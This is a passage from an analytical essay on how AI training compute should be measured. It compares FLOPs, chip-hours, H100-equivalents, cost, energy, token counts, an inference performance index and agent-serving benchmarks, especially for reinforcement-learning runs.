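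Training time will probably stop growing soon. Epoch AI expects training runs to reach about nine months around 2027, and thinks longer runs won't make economic sense. Developers could use more chips per run instead, but that works better for pretraining than for RL, where extra chips do little to shorten the slowest rollouts. Training also competes with serving customers for chips. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) cites an estimate that global capacity to serve tokens is growing 3- to 4-fold a year, while demand for tokens is growing about tenfold.

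### Did RL catch up with pretraining?

In 2025, Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale?* predicted that growth in RL compute would soon slow. OpenAI had used ten times as much RL compute for o3 as for o1, which came out four months earlier. If RL compute kept growing tenfold every few months, it would reach the scale of the largest training runs by 2026. After that, it could grow only as fast as total training compute, which was growing about fourfold a year at the time.

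The evidence behind the starting point mixed operation counts with hardware estimates. Epoch AI estimated from operation counts that R1's RL stage took 6 × 10²³ FLOPs and cost about $1 million. At $2 per chip-hour, which Epoch AI gives as a typical price, $1 million pays for 500,000 chip-hours, which implies that the chips ran at about 34% of peak. At 10% of peak, the same work would have cost $3.4 million, more than half the cost of DeepSeek-V3's pretraining.

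For NVIDIA's Llama-Nemotron Ultra, Epoch AI started from 140,000 H100-hours of RL and assumed 30% utilisation, which gave 1.5 × 10²³ FLOPs, though it noted that utilisation in RL might differ. By these estimates, R1's RL stage used 4 times as many FLOPs as Nemotron's. If both ran at 10% utilisation, Nemotron's FLOPs would fall to 5 × 10²², while R1's would stay the same because they were estimated from a count of operations, and the ratio would become 12. The assumed utilisation would cancel out of the ratio if both estimates started from chip-hours.

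Later developments broadly fit the prediction, at least in chip time. xAI's chart suggested that RL had caught up with pretraining by July 2025. In November 2025, Ord thought OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had almost reached that point. The best-documented case for 2026 is Beam, whose RL campaign probably took more than twice as many chip-hours as its pretraining.

Whether Beam's RL used more FLOPs than its pretraining depends on the average length of its rollouts, which is unpublished. By the usual count, its 100 million rollouts would match the FLOPs of pretraining only if they averaged about 180,000 tokens each. If they were shorter, RL would have used more chip-hours than pretraining but fewer FLOPs.

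### What FLOPs are still good for

Most uses of FLOP totals involve differences far larger than these errors. If pretraining keeps chips four times as busy as RL, a run's FLOP total can understate its hardware time relative to pure pretraining by at most a factor of four, and by a factor of 1.6 when RL takes half the run's time. Successive GPT generations up to GPT-4 differed in training compute by a factor of about 100. An error of a factor of four is too small to hide that difference, but it can easily change the order of two models released in the same year.

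The published estimates are no more precise than that. Epoch AI allows a factor of 3 for its most confident estimates, 10 for those it calls likely and 31 for those it calls speculative. In work on OpenAI's spending, it used a range of 1 to 5 × 10²⁵ FLOPs for GPT-4o and a hundredfold range for the video model Sora Turbo. For a single model, the uncertainty about utilisation is often small compared with the uncertainty about everything else.

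The error doesn't average out across many models, because low RL utilisation pushes almost every estimate in the same direction. Its effect on a long trend is still modest. Epoch AI finds that the training compute of leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with an interval of 4 to 6. If a shift to RL lowered the latest totals by a third, underlying growth over six years would be 5.3-fold a year, well inside the interval. The error can make estimates of growth over the latest year or two misleading.

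Another advantage of FLOPs is that, unlike chip-hours, they do not depend on the hardware or on how well the engineers used it. Ranking by chip-hours would put the synchronous run in the ThunderSync experiment far above the faster one, though the two models had learned about as much. Chip-hours on an H100 and a B200 are also not directly comparable, while a given calculation takes the same number of FLOPs on both.

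Another defence of FLOPs is that utilisation will improve, so the problem may shrink. Faster weight transfers, overlapping stages and better scheduling all help. But new hardware may lower utilisation. By the specifications Nesov uses, NVIDIA's Rubin chips read memory 2.75 times as fast as the GB200 generation but perform 4-bit arithmetic 3.5 times as fast. Decoding limited by memory would therefore run only 2.75 times as fast on Rubin, and its utilisation would fall by about a fifth.

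## What could be measured instead of FLOPs?

Most alternatives to FLOPs describe hardware use more directly, but they depend on which chips a developer used and how well its engineers used them. A cloud company or an electricity meter could supply some of these measurements, but only the developer can count the others.

### Chip-hours and H100-equivalents

Chip-hours include all the time an RL run loses to slow decoding, waiting for long rollouts, weight transfers and restarts. A developer can add them up from the records of the software that assigns chips to jobs, and a cloud company that rented out the chips could confirm the total from its bills. FLOPs are harder to check because counting them requires model details that developers often keep secret.

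Chip-hours make a badly organised run look bigger than a well-organised one, and the total also depends on which hours the developer counts. Counted from start to finish, Beam's pretraining took 3.2 million chip-hours, but only about 2.5 million of them were spent on steps that led to the final model. In RL, developers also have to decide whether to count the chips that serve judge models.

To compare hours on different chips, analysts convert the chips to H100-equivalents, usually by dividing a chip's peak arithmetic speed by that of an H100. Manufacturers publish peak speeds, so anyone can do the conversion. The correction can be large. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, Broadcom, which produces Google's TPU chips, shipped about 65% more of them in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, but their combined computing power doubled, to 2 million H100-equivalents, because the newer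 chips are faster.

H100-equivalents are a poor measure of generation speed because they are based on peak arithmetic speed and ignore how fast a chip reads its memory. An H200 counts as one H100 because the two have the same peak, although the H200 reads memory about 1.4 times as fast. An H20 counts as only 0.15 of an H100, although it also reads memory faster than an H100. In the RollArt experiment, six H20s (about 0.9 H100-equivalents) generated long chains of reasoning faster than two H800s (two H100-equivalents).

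### Dollars and energy

A dollar figure covers idle chips as well as busy ones, and it can include costs that chip-hours omit, such as the processors that run sandboxes. Prices also adjust for the type of chip, but only loosely. SemiAnalysis' *GB300 NVL72 vs H200* lists both chips' throughput and cost per million tokens at three speeds per user. Multiplying throughput by cost per token gives an implied hourly cost of roughly $1.45 for an H200 and $2.65 for a GB300. The GB300 costs less than twice as much per hour but produces 12 to 19 times as many tokens. If RL generation behaved the same way, two runs that spent the same on generation could differ six- to tenfold in the number of tokens generated.

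Company accounts are the main public source of figures on compute spending. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. That sum also covers serving customers and running experiments, so outsiders can't tell how much of it went to one training run. Prices also vary between buyers, and Denain and Wu's range for the H800 spans a factor of two.

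Data centre operators can meter energy. An idle chip draws less power than a busy one, so energy counts waiting time, but less heavily than computing time. This puts it somewhere between FLOPs and chip-hours. Energy becomes a worse guide over time because newer chips do more work per unit of energy. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI tripled its data centre power capacity in both 2024 and 2025, while its computing power grew around fourfold a year. Each megawatt therefore provided about a third more computing power than the year before. A run's energy total also depends on whether it includes cooling and networking.

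### Tokens

A developer could report how many tokens its model generated during RL and how many the trainer learned from. Neither number depends on the hardware or the skill of the engineers, and the difference between them shows how much text the system discarded. Together with the number of active parameters, they are enough to estimate FLOPs with the usual RL formula. Only the developer has these counts, though, and outsiders cannot easily check them.

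The main weakness of counting tokens is that a token takes far more chip time in a long context than in a short one. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates how fast all the GB200 and GB300 chips sold by the end of 2025 could generate text with Kimi K2.6, an open model with a trillion parameters. The estimate is 20 billion output tokens per second if each request has 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output. With 128,000 tokens of input, it falls to 500 million, a fortieth as many. The calculation assumes that the chips process each request's whole input from scratch, so the gap would probably be smaller for agents, which reuse most of their context from a cache.

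Totals that mix input and output are even harder to interpret. Google says it serves 1.2 billion tokens per second, and Epoch AI thinks this very likely includes input. If there were eight input tokens for each output token, only about 130 million of the 1.2 billion would be output. A token count for an RL run would be much more useful if the developer also gave the average context length during generation and counted new input, cached input and output separately.

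### FLOPs by stage, with a utilisation for each

Developers could also keep reporting FLOPs, but give separate totals for pretraining, generation and RL training, with a utilisation figure for each. Readers could then work out the chip time of each stage and still compare the amount of arithmetic across different hardware. The stage-by-stage table in *EngGPT2* comes close to this, although it puts all post-training in one row.

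Developers define utilisation differently, so it would be safer for them to publish the FLOPs, chip type and chip-hours of each stage and let readers calculate it. For example, a stage that performed 10²⁴ FLOPs in 14 million H200-hours ran at 2% of peak. Developers would still need a common rule on whether to count attention, judge models and discarded rollouts. Outsiders could not verify the split between stages, but a cloud company could at least confirm the total chip-hours.

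### Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index

H100-equivalents would suit generation better if the conversion reflected how fast chips generate text. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, November 2026) proposes such a conversion, Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index. It estimates how many requests a chip can serve at once when AI agents are using the model.

The Russian technology site iXBT describes the modelled workload in *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026). Each request has 262,000 tokens of context already in the cache, and the chips process about 1,000 new tokens. The result depends on five properties of the hardware:

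- arithmetic speed
- memory size
- memory bandwidth
- the speed of the links between chips
- support for low-precision number formats

By this measure, one GB300 equals eight H200s. Its peak 8-bit speed is only about 2.3 times that of an H200, if it matches the closely related B200.

A rough calculation with Qwen3-235B-A22B shows how such a gap can arise. A request with 262,000 tokens of context needs a cache of about 50 GB. Eight H200s have 658 GB left after storing the weights in a 16-bit format, which is enough for 13 requests, or 1.6 per chip. A rack of 72 GB300s has 20.7 TB of memory and needs only one copy of the weights because the chips are closely linked, so it has room for about 400 requests, or 5.6 per chip. That is 3.4 times as many per chip as on the H200s, although each GB300 has only twice the memory. The GB300 also has fast circuits for 4-bit arithmetic, which the H200 lacks.

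Li (2026), in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, applied the index to all the AI chips sold up to the second quarter of 2026. Over the previous year, their total capacity for serving agents had grown 4.6-fold (90% interval 4.2 to 5.1), while their total 8-bit FLOP/s had grown only 2.6-fold. Capacity per FLOP/s had therefore risen about 1.8-fold.

NVIDIA's Blackwell chips (the B200, GB200, B300 and GB300) provided 73% of agent-serving capacity but 50% of peak FLOP/s. Per peak FLOP/s, they thus provided about 2.7 times as much agent-serving capacity as all other chips did on average. Google's seventh-generation TPU provided around 14% of agent-serving capacity.

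Epoch AI expects growth to slow. Chips sold in the second quarter of 2026 added 3.3 times as much agent-serving capacity as those sold a year earlier, so additions grew more slowly than the total stock. The jump from the H200 to the GB300 was also unusually large. iXBT reports that the index rates NVIDIA's next platform, the Rubin VR200, at about 2.2 GB300s. Rubin also performs 4-bit arithmetic about 2.3 times as fast as the GB300, based on the specifications Nesov uses and Epoch AI's figures for the racks. FLOP/s and the index may therefore show nearly the same gain for that generation.

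#### The check on Kimi K3

The index describes what the hardware could do in principle, leaving out how mature the software is and how efficiently a particular model runs. When Epoch AI tested it on Kimi K3, a GB300's actual throughput was about half the modelled figure.

Shortfalls of this size are common. For its earlier estimates with Kimi K2.6, Epoch AI fitted a similar model to 111 measured runs of the closely related Kimi K2.5. In the best fit, chips reached 65% of their rated arithmetic speed and 30% of their rated memory bandwidth, although the bandwidth figure also reflects the time spent sending data between chips.

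The ratio of 8 and the 4.6-fold growth would still hold if every chip fell short by the same factor, but software improves more on some chips than on others, so the ratios may be off too. In SemiAnalysis' measurements, a GB300 matched 12 to 19 H200s, compared with 8 in the index, though the workload was different.

The growth figure also depends on the model used to estimate it. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the world's inference capacity at a fixed model size and context length was growing 3.4-fold a year. It reasoned that arithmetic speed was growing at that rate and would set the limit in the long run.

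#### Does the index fit RL?

The index suits RL generation better than FLOP/s does, because serving and RL both depend on memory. However, serving and RL still differ in ways that affect the ratio between chips.

People waiting for an answer need a minimum speed, which Epoch AI's estimates for Kimi K2.6 set at 35 tokens per second per user. An RL system can run each rollout more slowly and put more rollouts in each batch. Quilici, Shan and Ibarra (2026) observe in *AgentX* that the slowest settings, which produce the most tokens per chip, suit work where latency does not matter. In SemiAnalysis' comparison, the GB300's lead over the H200 was smallest, at 12-fold, at the setting with the highest throughput. RL developers may therefore gain less from new chips than companies serving users do. Speed still matters somewhat in RL, because slow rollouts cause waiting or staleness.

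The modelled context is also longer than in many RL runs. SemiAnalysis' four RL experiments capped rollouts at between 32,000 and 128,000 tokens, so the average context during generation would have been shorter. Shorter contexts make memory less of a constraint and reduce the advantage of chips with more memory.

The index also assumes that the 262,000 tokens are already in the cache, but asynchronous RL runs must rebuild caches after weight updates. Rebuilding caches, like the trainer's work, depends mostly on arithmetic speed. One could adapt the index to RL by modelling shorter contexts, removing the minimum speed and adding a cache rebuild every few minutes, and then use FLOP/s for the trainer's chips. This would still not capture the time chips spend waiting for the slowest rollouts.

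### Measured benchmarks

Two benchmarks measure real systems on similar work. SemiAnalysis runs InferenceX, whose newest part, AgentX, replays recorded sessions with coding agents. Artificial Analysis' *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026) introduced AgentPerf, which also replays coding sessions but counts how many agents a system can serve at once while meeting targets for speed and waiting time.

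| | AgentX | AgentPerf |
|---|---|---|
| Launch | August 2026 | June 2026 |
| Input per request | Median of 88,000 tokens in the DeepSeek V4 runs | Mean of about 27,000 tokens, at most about 131,000 |
| Result | Tokens per second per chip, per megawatt and per dollar, at many levels of load | Agents served per chip, per system and per megawatt, at 20, 60 or 180 tokens per second |
| Who set up the systems | SemiAnalysis, mostly from public recipes for open software; some runs use NVIDIA's or AMD's own software | NVIDIA for the B300 and GB300; Artificial Analysis for the H200 and AMD's MI355X |
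| Openness | Sessions, settings and logs are public | Test sessions are private; settings are public |

The results depend heavily on who configured each system. Artificial Analysis warns that the H200 and the MI355X may have more room for improvement than NVIDIA's newer chips, because no vendor tuned their settings. NVIDIA advertises that the GB300 serves up to 20 times as many agents per megawatt as the H200. That comparison is between a GB300 configured by NVIDIA and an H200 configured by Artificial Analysis, at the fastest target, 180 tokens per second. The target of 20 tokens per second would be closer to RL. Power here includes only the chips and their memory, not cooling, networking or other processors.

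Anyone can check AgentX's settings because, according to SemiAnalysis' *About InferenceX*, every result links to the public run that produced it. The text of AgentX's sessions is artificial, but their lengths, pauses and shared openings come from real use.

Software differences still affect the results. In SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 2.8T · Chip comparison*, when each user gets 72 tokens per second, each GB300 produces 19,064 tokens per second, 4.7 times the 4,015 from each B200. Quilici and colleagues explain that Kimi K3 is too large for one eight-chip B200 server, so it has to be split across servers. They add that until shortly before their article appeared in August, the open-source program vLLM could not combine the usual way of doing this with speculative decoding.

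The gap is even wider with the H200, for which neither NVIDIA nor vLLM's developers had prioritized Kimi K3. SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 2.8T · Performance per dollar* lists $4.85 per million tokens on an H200 and $0.054 on a GB300 at 107 tokens per second per user. The difference is 90-fold, versus 6- to 10-fold in the comparison above.

In both benchmarks, the weights stay fixed, so the systems never have to receive new weights or rebuild caches after an update. MLPerf Training, a benchmark that ranks systems by how fast they train a model, now covers RL itself. According to Hardwareluxx's *MLPerf Training v6.1*, the November 2026 round added a test that trains Qwen3.5-397B with GRPO. Timing the whole process would include generation, training and everything in between. But not every company ran every test, and the results go out of date quickly. In this round, better software alone made NVIDIA's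 chips 20 to 85% faster, depending on the model.

### Measuring the model instead of the input

All of these units measure what goes into a model or how fast chips run it. OpenAI has proposed measuring the model itself by its perplexity, which reflects how well it predicts text it has not seen. Perplexity is *e* raised to the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to each token that came next. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one quarter would have a perplexity of 4.

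OpenAI published how the perplexity of its models had improved in pretraining and called on other developers to do the same, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #196* (2026). The Next Web reported that on 30 November 2026 OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, with perplexity as a possible measure. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, which gave Anthropic's own figures but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game and would push developers towards more RL. OpenAI's figures describe models before RL, and RL can make a model more capable without changing these figures. A limit on perplexity would therefore leave RL unrestricted, while a limit on FLOPs would at least cover RL's arithmetic.

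### Two runs in every unit

Suppose two developers each train a model with 100 billion active parameters on H200s. One uses 15 trillion tokens of pretraining text and 1.25 trillion tokens of rollouts, and the other uses 5 trillion tokens of each. Both train on every token they generate. Utilisation is 20% in pretraining, 2% for the generator and 10% for the RL trainer, which is close to SemiAnalysis' first RL experiment.

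The last column shows the RL-heavy run on GB300s, assuming a GB300 generates eight times as fast as an H200, as in the index, and trains 2.3 times as fast. Costs are based on SemiAnalysis' hourly figures, and energy is based on the rated power of the chips alone, which is 0.7 kilowatts for an H200 and 1.4 for a GB300.

| Unit | Pretraining-heavy run, H200s | RL-heavy run, H200s | RL-heavy run, GB300s |
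|---|---|---|---|
| Total FLOPs | 10 × 10²⁴ | 7 × 10²⁴ | 7 × 10²⁴ |
| FLOPs in pretraining | 9 × 10²⁴ | 3 × 10²⁴ | 3 × 10²⁴ |
| FLOPs in generation | 0.25 × 10²⁴ | 1 × 10²⁴ | 1 × 10²⁴ |
| FLOPs in RL training | 0.75 × 10²⁴ | 3 × 10²⁴ | 3 × 10²⁴ |
| Tokens generated | 1.25 trillion | 5 trillion | 5 trillion |
| Tokens trained on, both stages | 16.25 trillion | 10 trillion | 10 trillion |
| Chip-hours | 18.3 million | 26.7 million | 7.2 million |
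| H100-equivalent hours, by FLOP/s | 18.3 million | 26.7 million | 16.7 million |
| Generator hours in H200-equivalents, by the index | 3.5 million | 14.0 million | 14.0 million |
| Cost | $26 million | $39 million | $19 million |
| Energy | 12.8 GWh | 18.7 GWh | 10.1 GWh |

On the same chips, the RL-heavy run performs 30% fewer FLOPs than the pretraining-heavy run and trains on fewer tokens, but it occupies the chips for 46% longer, costs more, uses more energy and generates more tokens.

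On GB300s, the RL-heavy run again takes fewer chip-hours, less money and less energy than the pretraining-heavy run, although the model does the same work. Its H100-equivalent hours also fall, from 26.7 to 16.7 million, because converting by FLOP/s understates how much faster the new chips generate tokens. If a GB300 were equivalent to only four H200s in practice, the RL-heavy run would take 20.7 million H100-equivalent hours, more than the pretraining-heavy run, but would still cost less.

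Which run takes more chip-hours on the H200s depends on the assumed utilisation. With pretraining at 20%, the two runs take equal chip time if RL as a whole reaches 10%; in the table it reaches 5%. If RL reached 31%, as in the best ThunderSync run, the pretraining-heavy run would be larger in chip-hours as well as in FLOPs.
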